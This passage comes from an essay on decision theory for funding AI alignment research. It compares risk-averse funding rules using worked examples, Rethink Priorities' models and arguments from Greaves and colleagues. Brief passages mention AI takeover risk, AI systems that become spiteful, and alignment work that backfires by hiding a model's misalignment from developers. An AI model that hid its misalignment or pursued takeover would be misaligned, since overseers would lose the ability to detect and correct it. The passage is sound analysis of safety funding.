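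Estimates of these futures' likelihood also differ. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are about as likely as extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction.

### How many near misses are acceptable?

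Suppose a miserable future is worth −100 and has a probability of 0.02, extinction is worth 0, and a good future is worth 100. A research project moves one percentage point of probability away from extinction. A share m of that point goes to the miserable future through near misses, and the rest goes to the good one.

A funder who goes by expected utility accepts the project as long as m is below 0.5, since the good future is exactly as good as the miserable one is bad. For a funder with r(p) = p², the answer also depends on g, the probability of the good future. Let m be 0.2, so that the project raises the probability of the good future by 0.008 and that of the miserable one by 0.002. If g is 0.7, the REU changes as follows:

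- **Without the project:** −100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.7² × 100 = 45.04
- **With the project:** −100 + 0.978² × 100 + 0.708² × 100 = 45.77

The project gains 0.73 units, slightly more than its expected gain of 0.6. If g is 0.1 and extinction is correspondingly more likely, the REU falls from −2.96 to −3.19. The funder should then reject the project, even though its expected gain is still 0.6.

For small projects, each unit gained between extinction and the good future has a weight of 2g. Each unit lost between extinction and the miserable future has a weight of 2 × 0.98, because the world had a 98% chance of avoiding misery. The funder accepts the project if g × (1 − m) is greater than 0.98 × m, which means that m must be below g/(g + 0.98). The same reasoning gives the limits for other exponents:

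| Exponent k | Highest acceptable m if g = 0.7 | Highest acceptable m if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

These limits hardly depend on how likely misery is to begin with. If its probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the limits for k = 2 would still be about 0.41 and 0.09. They depend much more on how bad misery is. If the miserable future were worth −1,000, the limit under expected utility would fall to 0.09, and the limits for k = 2 would be about 0.07 and 0.01.

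A project can exceed the limit even if it has no special tendency to cause near misses. Suppose it raises the probabilities of the good and miserable futures in proportion, as Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund does. If the probability of misery is 0.02 and g is 0.7, m is about 0.03, far below the limit of 0.42. But if g is 0.1, m is about 0.17, above the limit of 0.09. So a pessimist who squares probabilities should reject this project, while an optimist with the same risk function should accept it.

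### Which hard-world research gains

Research that makes the miserable future less likely does best under this ranking. The next table uses r(p) = p² to compare it with two projects that prevent extinction. Each project moves one percentage point of probability.

| Project | Gain in expected utility | REU gain if g = 0.7 | REU gain if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns misery into extinction | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
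| Turns extinction into a good future | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| Prevents extinction, with 20% near misses | 0.60 | 0.73 | −0.23 |

The gain from preventing misery is the same for optimists and pessimists, because it depends on the chance of avoiding the miserable future, which is 98% in both cases. So pessimists don't face the penalty here that they face when funding research against extinction. If g is 0.1, lowering the probability of misery by about a tenth of a percentage point is worth as much to pessimists as shifting a full percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future. Lowering the probability of misery by a full point, as in the table, would mean halving it, which is a lot to ask of any project.

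Some of this work is hard-world research in the strictest sense. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* describes fail-safe measures, which are meant to prevent vast amounts of suffering if alignment fails. They needn't save humanity to be worth funding. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies what kinds of training might make AI systems spiteful, including training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It also wants AI companies to adopt "safe Pareto improvements", ways for AI systems to bargain that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise be. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* reports that its research still focuses on personas and bargaining. The Center also studies how its own proposals could backfire, which is sensible, since a project that accidentally made misery more likely would do as much harm as a successful one does good.

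The Alignment Research Center's approach could also do well. If its methods showed that a model would behave badly in untested situations, developers could hold the model back whether its alignment was a near miss or a wide one. Research is most likely to lose out if it gives AI systems a fuller grasp of human values without making it much more certain that they will act on those values.

Partial success also becomes a possible harm. A moonshot that either works completely or does nothing has an m of zero, however unlikely it is to work. A project that often gets alignment half right could have a high m, even if it is much more likely than the moonshot to achieve something.

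## How do the numbers change for a funder who is averse to making no difference?

A funder with difference-making risk aversion hates spending money for nothing. A moonshot that will probably achieve nothing is therefore a serious problem for this funder, though not a special problem for one who ranks futures by how good they are. The difference-making funder can still use Buchak's formula, but ranks the differences the project might make, with doing nothing set at zero.

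Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding 1,000,000 units of value and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is 100. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is

0 + (1/10,000)² × 1,000,000 = 0.01.

A guaranteed gain of 50 has half the expected value of the long shot, but this funder values it 5,000 times as highly. Because the funder's rule squares the probability of success, any project that either adds a fixed amount or does nothing is worth its expected value multiplied by that probability.

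Now add a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the project backfires and does equal harm. The expected value barely changes, falling from 100 to 99. But the risk-weighted value becomes

−1,000,000 + 0.999999² × 1,000,000 + 0.0001² × 1,000,000 ≈ −2 + 0.01 = −1.99.

The funder should now reject the project. The rule squares the small chance of success but roughly doubles the small chance of harm, since 1 − (1 − q)² is about 2q when q is small. The project would be worth funding only if it were about 20,000 times as likely to succeed as to do equal harm.

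A funder who is averse to bad outcomes would value the same project very differently. For this funder, a small chance of causing a catastrophe just cancels an equal chance of preventing one. Suppose the million units are the gap between catastrophe and survival, and the survival probability P is 0.9. The project is then worth about 180 units without the chance of harm and 178 with it.

### Comparing alignment programmes

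A funder can be averse to making no difference without being averse to hard-world research. If a mainstream programme and a hard-world programme each have a 1% chance of turning a catastrophe worth 0 into a survival worth 100, the funder values both at 0.01² × 100 = 0.01. The programmes tie, as they did for the outcome-averse funder, but each is now worth a hundredth of its expected value.

A small side benefit is enough to break this tie. Suppose the mainstream programme also makes AI systems slightly more useful, which adds 0.1 units whatever happens. The mainstream programme is then worth 0.11, eleven times as much as the hard-world programme. For the outcome-averse funder in the earlier example with easy, middle and hard worlds, the same side benefit would raise the mainstream programme's value only from 1.42 to 1.52.

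The funder also puts less emphasis on preventing catastrophe. In an earlier example, one programme moved 0.0125 of probability from a catastrophe worth 0 to a good future worth 80, and another moved 0.05 from the good future to an excellent one worth 100. The outcome-averse funder valued the first programme about two and a half times as much as the second. The difference-averse funder values the second four times as much as the first, at 0.05 compared with 0.0125, because it is four times as likely to make a difference.

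Side effects can reverse the order in favour of the moonshot, because a funder who is averse to making no difference is even more averse to making things worse. Suppose the mainstream programme has a 1.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of causing one, perhaps by hiding misalignment that developers would otherwise have noticed. Its value is −100 + 0.998² × 100 + 0.012² × 100, or about −0.39. A hard-world moonshot with a 1% chance of success and no chance of doing harm is worth 0.01, so it ranks higher.

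### What counts as a difference?

So far, a project has counted as making a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A funder might instead count any reduction in risk as a difference, even if nobody ever learns whether it mattered. The earlier example compared a reliable programme, which is sure to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, with a moonshot that has a 10% chance of removing the danger entirely. If preventing the catastrophe is worth 100 units and only actual prevention counts, each project has a 1% chance of making a difference and is worth 0.01 units. If reductions in risk count, the reliable programme is sure to deliver 1 unit, while the moonshot has a 10% chance of delivering 10 units, which is worth only 0.1.

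The Alignment Research Center is an example of how much depends on this. Christiano estimated that it would cut takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, a reduction worth 0.4 units in expectation. The next table uses the crude assumption that the whole reduction comes from a 10% chance of success. In the third row, success matters only if existing methods break down, which has a 25% probability (the middle of Christiano's range).

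| What the funder counts | Possible difference | Value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| The overall cut in risk, treated as known | 0.4 units for certain | 0.40 |
| The cut in risk, which depends on the research succeeding | 10% chance of 4 units | 0.04 |
| The cut in risk, which also depends on existing methods failing | 2.5% chance of 16 units | 0.01 |
| Whether the research actually prevents a takeover | 0.4% chance of 100 units | 0.0016 |

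The expected value is 0.4 in every row, but the risk-weighted value varies by a factor of 250. As with the funder who ranked worlds instead of outcomes, the answer depends on how finely the funder divides up the uncertainty. In the last row, a 1 in 125,000 chance that the research causes a takeover would be enough to wipe out its value.

### The Rethink Priorities models

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities seems to be the fullest numerical comparison of these attitudes. It compares efforts to reduce existential risk with global health and animal welfare programmes. Besides the REU model with eight states of the world, Duffy used three models of difference-making.

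Difference-making REU, which she developed with Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's formula to the changes a project causes, as in the examples above. A project to reduce existential risk gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Weighted linear utility (WLU) gives credit on the same terms but weights the results differently. Bottomley and Williamson defend the rule in *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024). Each result x has a weight w(x), which is larger for worse results, and the value of an option is

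WLU = Σ p × w(x) × x / Σ p × w(x),

where p is the probability of each result. The weight depends on how good or bad the result is, rather than on its rank. To see the effect, suppose that making no difference has a weight of 1, gaining a million units has a weight of 0.1 and losing a million has a weight of 1.9. (These weights are only illustrative.) The long shot is then worth about 10 units without the chance of harm and about 8.1 with it. It becomes worthless only if success is less than 19 times as likely as equal harm, compared with about 20,000 times under the squared rule. So these weights are much more forgiving of long odds, though they still punish a project that could easily backfire.

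Bottomley and Williamson object that REU can't make a person more cautious as the stakes rise. Multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand leaves REU's ranking of the options unchanged. They also object that REU violates betweenness, an axiom which says that someone who values two options equally should put the same value on a random choice between them. With r(p) = p², a guaranteed 25 units and a coin toss for 100 are both worth 25. But if another coin decides which of the two the person gets, the gamble is worth only 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75. WLU avoids this problem because mixing two options with the same weighted average leaves the average unchanged.

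Duffy applied WLU to the difference a project makes and set the value of the rest of the world to zero. She notes that people dispute whether the rule should include that background value, and says that estimating it currently seems intractable.

Duffy's remaining model, expected difference made, counts reductions in risk even if no catastrophe would have happened. Nobody knows how much a given project reduces risk, so she made many estimates and gave extra weight to the worst ones to represent ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. She also ran a version of REU with the same adjustment.

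### How the projects scored

The study models two generic types of project, which Duffy calls "risky" and "conservative", rather than any particular alignment agenda. The risky project has a larger expected benefit than the conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect, and it is less clear whether that effect would be good or bad. The effects last 100 to 1,000 years in the near-term versions and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the long-term versions.

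The table gives some of the study's scores. Those in the REU columns are for moderate risk aversion, and those under headings that mention ambiguity aversion use the higher level.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU with high ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU | Expected difference made, high ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Long-term conservative | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
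| Near-term risky | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Near-term conservative | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are orders of magnitude per $1,000 spent. A score of 4 means at least 10,000 risk-weighted units of benefit, and a score of −5 means a result worse than −100,000. The units can differ between columns, so it is best to compare scores within a column. For example, the long-term risky project's fall from 5 to 4 doesn't show that REU makes it a tenth as valuable. The project ranks first in both columns. Under difference-making REU, it ranks last, far below doing nothing, and WLU also gives it a score of −5.

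In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about these models, Clatterbuck (2024) said that people who want to avoid the worst outcomes will probably favour work on existential risk more than they would under expected value. The scores don't clearly support this. The long-term risky project's lead over malaria nets falls from about four orders of magnitude under expected value to about three under REU, although whole-number scores are too coarse to read much into the change.

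The negative scores under difference-making REU arise because some of the simulated projects cause a catastrophe. A low chance of success can't make a score negative by itself, since a project that either helps or does nothing always has a positive value under this rule, even if it's tiny. Hard-world research shares the risky project's low chance of success, but not necessarily its chance of doing harm. Theoretical work could presumably backfire too, for instance by giving developers false confidence in a dangerous system. A funder would have to estimate the chance of harm before applying Duffy's result to hard-world research.

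The study's road safety campaign is closer to a harmless long shot. It has about a 24% chance of getting a law passed, and its expected value is about the same as malaria nets'. Low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts its relative value by at least half, but the campaign is still better than doing nothing.

The conservative projects' scores depend heavily on what counts as a difference. The long-term conservative project scores −3 if only catastrophes it actually prevents count, and 4 if reducing risk counts. Such a project will probably reduce the risk a little, but it will almost certainly not be the reason the world survives. The long-term risky project scores −5 either way.

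Clatterbuck describes an assumption from one of Duffy's related models that helps explain why. A project has a 20% chance of affecting existential risk at all, and if it does, a 55% chance that the effect is good. That gives an 11% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it. If a good effect is worth 1 unit and a bad one is worth −0.5, the expected value is 0.065, but the risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² is −0.5 + 0.91² × 0.5 + 0.11² × 1, or about −0.07. If the chance of lowering the risk were 81%, with the same 9% chance of raising it, the risk-weighted value would be about 0.57. A project that is likely to succeed can therefore have positive value despite a real chance of harm, but a moonshot is unlikely to succeed.

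### How averse is "moderately" averse?

Rethink Priorities expresses these levels of risk aversion as a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1%. A risk-averse person requires a higher chance, which is 5% at the moderate level in the table.

For risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, this choice determines k, because the person is indifferent when r(p) × 1,000 = 10. The next table applies each level to the long shot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding a million units.

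| Chance of saving 1,000 needed to give up a sure 10 | k | Value of the long shot | Value with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 3% | 1.31 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 1.54 | 0.71 | −0.83 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.01 | −1.99 |

The square is therefore stricter than Duffy's moderate level, which is close to Pettigrew's exponent of 1.5. But even someone who requires only a 3% chance would much rather have a sure 50 units than this long shot. Duffy found that at this level, difference-making REU already recommends against all the existential-risk projects in her study. At the 5% level, the Alignment Research Center's 0.4% chance of preventing a takeover would be worth about 0.02 units, which is more than ten times its value under the square but only about a twentieth of its expected value.

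Duffy explained in a discussion of a later Rethink Priorities tool that she chose the 5% level using her own intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 only if that chance was above 5%. The poll is weak evidence of how cautious people are. It also can't reveal whether they fear a bad outcome or a wasted effort, because both attitudes lead to the same choice when nothing else is uncertain.

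### Later tools and the limits of the numbers

Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a public tool in which users can enter their own assumptions. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the tool gives it zero or negative value in the simulations where it fails. Taking 30% off every result instead would give the same average but hide the cases that a difference-averse funder worries about most.

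The estimates are also unstable. With a long future and 150,000 simulations, the average value of an existential-risk project alternates between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of simulations. The tool also assumes that its inputs are independent. Its developers warn that if projects were most likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread fastest through space, reducing existential risk might have a hugely negative expected value.

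The tool includes a small project and a very large one on AI misalignment, but neither represents a particular research agenda. When a user questioned the results for existential-risk projects, the Rethink Priorities team replied that people should put "very little trust" in the default inputs. The team had tried to base these inputs on the best evidence and expert opinion but couldn't agree on the values.

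Clatterbuck was slightly more specific about AI work, though she told her audience to treat her suggestions with a lot of caution. She guessed that governance and evaluations look fairly safe under every kind of risk aversion, that a pause in AI development looks riskier because it might let malicious actors get ahead, and that building new agentic capabilities looks bad. She didn't rank theoretical alignment research.

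Rethink Priorities has continued to build tools for donors. Its chief executive, Marcus Davis, describes the newer Donor Compass as a simplification, with a quiz for most users and an advanced mode for people with detailed views. Duffy's 2023 results still appear to be the most detailed comparison of attitudes to risk across existential-risk projects.

Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs to those results are guesses. The results also apply to small amounts of money spent at one time. The study works out what each attitude implies for funding but doesn't establish that anyone should have that attitude. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review of the series that includes the study, makes the same point about the whole series. A separate question is whether aversion to making no difference is compatible with wanting the world to be better.

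Duffy's model of existential risk also leaves out futures with extreme suffering, though she suggests adding them in later work. This omission could matter a great deal for a difference-averse funder. The earlier project moves one percentage point of probability away from extinction, and a share m of that point goes to a miserable future as bad as the good one is good. An outcome-averse funder who squares probabilities, and who gives the good future a 70% chance and the miserable one a 2% chance, accepts the project if m is below about 42%. For a difference-averse funder with the same risk function, the limit is about 0.5%.

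## Is aversion to making no difference compatible with wanting the world to be better?

Most people who worry about wasting a donation would say they want the world to be better, but Greaves and colleagues argue that the two can conflict. They define pure benevolence as preferring one thing to another exactly when the first is better. They show that a funder who is averse to risk in the difference they make will sometimes choose an option that is worse for the world.

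This objection allows for thinking about one's own contribution. A funder who maximises the expected difference they make will choose the same options as one who maximises the expected value of the world, because subtracting what would have happened anyway changes the expected value of every option by the same amount. The problem arises when the funder applies risk aversion after that subtraction.

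### Swap and sweeten

Their main example, "Swap and sweeten", is about a fair coin toss. The first table shows how good the world will be, where x is a small positive number.

| How good the world is | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x were zero, both options would give an even chance of 10 or 20, and going from A to B would only swap which side of the coin brings the 20. The sweetener, x, makes B better because B then has the same chance as A of reaching 10 or 20 and a higher chance of exceeding 20. B therefore stochastically dominates A.

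The second table subtracts what happens if the agent does nothing.

| Difference the agent makes | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 0 | 20 + x |

Now A looks safe and B looks like a gamble. With r(p) = p², a difference-averse agent values A at 10 and B at (20 + x)/4, so it picks A whenever x is below 20. If x is 19, this agent chooses an even chance of 10 or 20 over an even chance of 10 or 39. An outcome-averse agent with the same risk function values A at 12.5 and B at 12.5 + x/4, so it picks B for any positive x.

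Greaves and colleagues illustrate the example with a different kind of caution, expected utility with the square root of the difference as the utility. The threshold is again 20, because A's utility of √10 equals B's expected utility of half of √(20 + x) when x is 20. A footnote in the 2022 working paper gives the threshold as 2.5, which is wrong for these tables but right for the version in a talk based on the same work, where B also adds x if the coin lands heads. The error doesn't affect the argument, which needs only some positive x, but the correct figure makes the agent's preference look much worse. Milder risk aversion lowers the threshold without removing it. With an exponent of 1.5, the agent still picks A until x reaches about 8.3.

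A defender could deny that benevolent people must respect stochastic dominance. Difference-averse agents do respect a weaker condition, statewise dominance, which rules out choosing an option that is worse however the coin lands. Choosing A doesn't violate this condition, because A is better than B if the coin lands heads. But the defender then has to explain why it matters whether the better result comes with heads or tails, since someone who cares only about how good the world is has no reason to mind.

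### The same swap with alignment grants

Alignment funders can violate stochastic dominance without such a carefully built example. If catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes, any project that raises the survival probability P dominates doing nothing. Yet the difference-averse funder in the earlier example assigned a value of −0.39 to a mainstream programme with a 1.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of causing one. This funder would rather do nothing, even though the programme makes survival one percentage point more likely. To accept the 0.2% risk, they would need at least a 6.3% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

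The swap also shows what the funder misses when no grant can backfire. Suppose the future is equally likely to go badly (value 0) or well (value 100). One grant adds 10 units only if the future would otherwise go badly, as hard-world research might. A second adds 10 units only if the future would go well anyway. A third adds 3 units in either case. The last two columns use r(p) = p².

| | Future goes badly | Future goes well | Gain for an outcome-averse funder | Value for a difference-averse funder |
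|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| Helps if things go badly | 10 | 100 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Helps if things go well | 0 | 110 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Helps either way | 3 | 103 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The grant for the bad future narrows the gap between the two futures from 100 to 90, and the grant for the good future widens it to 110. The difference-averse funder values the two grants equally, because each has an even chance of adding 10 units and subtracting the background removes the difference between the two futures. If the grant for the good future added 11 units, this funder would choose it over the other. An outcome-averse funder would choose it only if it added more than 30 units.

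The difference-averse funder prefers the third grant, although it has the lowest expected value and leaves the world as risky as before. None of these grants dominates another, so the funder hasn't violated stochastic dominance here. The funder has chosen certainty about their own contribution over a reduction in the risk to everyone.

Some donors reach a similar verdict by ignoring tiny probabilities. Greaves and colleagues point out that in these cases the chance that the donor's own money prevents the disaster is tiny, but the chance of the disaster is not. If donors applied the same policy to what happens in the world, rather than to the difference they make, it would not justify ignoring a 10% risk of catastrophe.

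### Two safe choices and a certain loss

A group of difference-averse people can do even worse. In "Anticorrelated altruistic risks", Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. The safe one saves two lives for certain but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects always have opposite results, so if both people choose them, exactly one succeeds.

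| Lives saved, net of harm | Renzo chooses safe | Renzo chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Rio chooses safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Rio chooses risky | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

With r(p) = p², each of them values the risky project at 1 and the safe one at 2 − x. If x is 0.5, both choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of three lives. They could have been certain of saving four by both choosing the risky project. The version in the talk doesn't need the harm. The safe project saves two lives and the risky one saves five or none, so two cautious people save four lives when they could have been certain of saving five.

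Well-meaning people often fail to coordinate for ordinary reasons. Two friends who can't phone each other may go to different restaurants, or both go to one that neither likes best because each expects the other to be there. A phone call would fix that, but it wouldn't help Rio and Renzo, because Rio prefers the safe project even if Renzo promises to take the risky one.

If they were averse to bad outcomes instead, a call would work. Once Renzo had committed to the risky project, Rio could make the total a certain four by joining him, which is better than an even chance of 1.5 or 5.5. Greaves and colleagues use the term "strong collective defeat" for the failure in which agents agree on the probabilities, but every stable combination of their choices is certain to turn out worse than some other combination. They prove that it can't happen to expected utility maximisers who share the same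 values. The proof extends to people who share one ranking that is averse to bad outcomes, since nobody has a reason to move away from the combination they all rank highest.

Outcome-averse people with different degrees of caution have no such protection. In a further example, Hong is risk-averse about outcomes, Liu is risk-neutral, and each chooses between A and B. With suitable numbers, the results are as follows:

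| Lives saved (heads or tails) | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 10 or 210 |
| Hong chooses B | 80 for certain | 40 or 140 |

Liu ranks options by the average number of lives saved, so she prefers B whatever Hong does. If Hong squares probabilities, she also prefers B whatever Liu does. Together they save either 40 or 140 lives, but would have saved ten more in each case if both had chosen A. Greaves and colleagues reply that this pair fails only because their attitudes differ, while Rio and Renzo have identical attitudes and still fail. The distinction is fair, but it makes the collective argument less decisive than "Swap and sweeten", which involves only one person.

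Rio and Renzo could also escape by being averse to risk in the difference they make together. It's then hard to say why the group should include only those two, and Greaves and colleagues expect this line of thought to lead back to ordinary benevolence. Even a group that included everyone would face "Swap and sweeten", though, because nobody chooses how the coin lands. (Funders can also hedge against one another's bets, which raises further questions.)

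Aversion to unknown probabilities in one's own impact does somewhat better because it needn't violate stochastic dominance, but it can still lead to collective defeat. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. One donor's project succeeds if the ball drawn from her chosen urn is black, and the other's succeeds if the ball drawn from his is red. A success saves 10 lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If both donors choose the same urn, exactly one of them succeeds. Donors who dislike unknown probabilities enough will both choose the known urn and save 10 lives, when choosing the unknown urn together would have guaranteed the equivalent of 10.5. Rethink Priorities' models that penalised unknown probabilities in a project's effects are open to the same objection.

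### When nobody knows how good the world is

One defence is practical. A donor can estimate how many lives a shipment of malaria nets will save, but not how much value the universe contains. Perhaps the best way to improve the world is to focus on the part one understands, much as parents may do more good by caring for their own children than by dividing their attention among all children.

This is a good reason to think in terms of differences, but not to be averse to risk in them. A funder who maximises the expected difference doesn't need to know the background value either, and avoids both problems above.

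Uncertainty about background value may even count against the difference-averse rule. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that with enough of this uncertainty, options with higher expected value often stochastically dominate the alternatives, even when they wouldn't without it. Suppose one grant adds 1 unit for certain and another has a 10% chance of adding 20 units. For any given level of total value, the sure grant gets the world to that level only if the background would have fallen short by 1 unit or less. The risky grant can make up a shortfall of up to 20 units, but has only a 10% chance of working. If shortfalls of every size up to 20 are about equally likely, the risky grant is about twice as likely to get the world there. This holds for every level, so the risky grant dominates. A difference-averse funder who squares probabilities values it at only 0.2 units and takes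 the sure grant.

The result doesn't show that hard-world research dominates malaria nets, because it assumes that the background is independent of whether the grant works and that uncertainty about the background spans a much wider range than anything the grant could change. Hard-world research pays off mainly when other things have gone badly, which conflicts with the first assumption, and the stakes may be the whole human future, which would conflict with the second. Tarsney also argues that stochastic dominance doesn't require people to accept the most extreme gambles, in which a minuscule chance of a vast payoff outweighs everything else.

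To use the difference-averse rule only where it is safe, a funder would have to know about the background, which they said they didn't know. In "Swap and sweeten", safety depends on how much better the world would have been after heads than after tails. B dominates A only if that gap is between 10 and 10 + x units. If the gap were 5 or 50, and x were small, A would be a defensible choice.

Suppose the background is independent of the grants and has a lowest possible value. Then the risky option can't dominate if its worst result is worse than the cautious option's worst result. If the background has no lowest value, the long shot can dominate the sure grant even though the sure grant adds at least 1 unit and the long shot may add nothing. The defence therefore works best for the funders who need it least, those who know a fair amount about the background.

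### Being the one who made the difference

Other defences rest on the claim that making a difference is valuable in itself. People seem to care about what an action actually caused. If two people drive home drunk and one hits a child, most of us blame that driver more, even though the other was just as reckless. If actual harm adds to blame, perhaps actual good adds to the worth of an action, and a funder could reasonably want to be fairly sure of achieving some good.

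But the drivers had the same reason to leave the car behind. Luck affects how we judge them afterwards, but it doesn't change what they should have done. Similarly, a funder whose long shot succeeds may deserve more praise than one whose long shot fails, but it doesn't follow that either should have chosen a safer grant.

Caring about being the cause can also be selfish. Greaves and colleagues imagine a drowning child and two passers-by, with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. A defender can reply that it doesn't matter who makes a difference, as long as somebody does. That would explain why people object when *other* donors spend millions on something that will probably achieve nothing, since that objection can't come from concern for their own record. It would also imply that humanity's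 effort to prevent an AI catastrophe was partly wasted if the catastrophe was never going to happen. The waste is real, since the money could have helped somebody, but an ordinary expected value calculation already includes it. The defender needs a reason to count it again.

Improvement might also be good in itself. A life that starts in misery and ends in joy seems better to many people than one with the same total happiness in the opposite order. But this is an odd reason to be averse to making no difference. Improvement means that things are better than before, whereas a funder's difference is the gap between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. Research that prevents a catastrophe makes a difference, but it may leave the world no better than it was before.

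Wanting to make a large difference can also be perverse. Another of the paper's characters, Jon, hears about a landslide and can help with the rescue. If it was severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it was mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who only wants to make the biggest difference should hope that it was severe. Greaves and colleagues compare this to hoping for a worse illness because treatment would win back more years. A patient who would lose 20 years of life might regain 6 of them, while one who would lose 3 might regain 2. Treatment makes a bigger difference to the first patient, who still dies 13 years earlier than the second. Jon can't affect how severe the landslide was, so hoping it was severe does no harm, but he isn't hoping for a better world.

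Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who feel this way want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who pays for malaria nets may have saved hundreds of children, while one who pays for work on extinction risk will probably turn out to have given up the money for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable and don't call it immoral, but they doubt that it is coherent in someone who looks for meaning through benevolence. Once such a donor sees that an aversion to making no difference can make the world worse, benevolence without that aversion should seem more meaningful.

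That argument won't persuade a donor who openly wants some visible achievement as well as a better world. Wanting such an achievement is a personal goal, like wanting to write a novel, and people may spend some of their own money on it. It is a much weaker justification for a foundation or a government agency, which spends other people's money and has no life of its own to make meaningful.

### Repairing the rule

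The standard rule is also biased towards doing nothing. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, a tornado will strike only if a funder does nothing, and in the other, only if the funder acts. The world is worth 1 without the tornado and 0 with it. Acting makes a difference of +1 or −1, which is worth −0.5 under r(p) = p², although the chance of a tornado hasn't changed. Almost any sizeable grant will alter distant chance events in this way, so a funder who applied the rule literally would do nothing.

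A possible repair is to sort the outcomes before comparing them. The funder lists the results of doing nothing and the results of the grant, each from worst to best, and compares the results in the same position. The tornado grant now makes no difference, which seems right. In "Swap and sweeten", A still adds 10 to both results, while B adds 10 to the worse one and 10 + x to the better one, so the agent chooses B. More generally, a funder who sorts will always respect stochastic dominance.

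Long shots gain much less from this. If catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes, sorting removes the special penalty for projects that might backfire, because only the net change in P counts. The penalty for a low chance of success remains. The next table compares three options, each with an expected value of 1 unit, again with r(p) = p².

| Option | Standard difference-averse value | Value after sorting |
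|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 unit for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.2% chance of preventing one, 0.2% chance of causing one | −0.39 | 0.01 |

Sorting doesn't fix the other problems either. The grant that helps when the future goes badly still ties with the one that helps when it goes well, since each adds 10 units to one of the two sorted results. Rio and Renzo still both choose the safe project. If Renzo takes the risky project, the total without Rio is 0 or 4. The safe project adds 2 − x to both results, while the risky one adds 4 to the worse result and nothing to the better one, so Rio's values are the same as before.

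A more radical repair is to stop treating inaction as special and compare each option with one picked at random from everything on offer. Suppose the funder is choosing between a sure unit and a 1% chance of 100 units. With a risk function that squares probabilities, the two tie at −0.74. If doing nothing is added to the list, the sure unit scores −0.22, the long shot −0.55 and doing nothing −1.22. The added option scores worst, yet it breaks the tie in favour of the sure unit. This happens because the sure unit always beats doing nothing, while the long shot does so only 1% of the time.

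The funder could instead use each option as the baseline in turn. To compare the long shot with the sure unit, they would value the change from the sure unit to the long shot, value the reverse change, and see which is higher. With the square, both changes are worth −0.99. Switching from the long shot to the sure unit is also a gamble, because it carries a 1% chance of losing 99 units.

The tie results from squaring the probabilities. A funder who does this values a gamble at the average of the worse of two draws from it, which equals its expected value minus half the average gap between the draws. Reversing the comparison flips the sign of the expected value but doesn't change the gap, so the gap cancels out when the two directions are compared. A funder who squares probabilities and makes every comparison in both directions will therefore rank any number of options by expected value. With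 an exponent of 1.5 the sure unit wins, and with an exponent of 3 the long shot wins, so under this version of the rule a more cautious funder can be the one who backs the long shot.

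## What should a risk-averse funder do when others are funding too?

An outcome-averse funder cares about how the world turns out, which depends on everyone's grants. Buchak applies this to splitting money between causes, starting with a case where only the effects of the donor's own gifts are uncertain. A donor has $200 for two charities, A and B. Each $100 adds 2 units of good if the charity's method works well and 1 unit if it doesn't. Each method has an even chance of working well, independently of the other.

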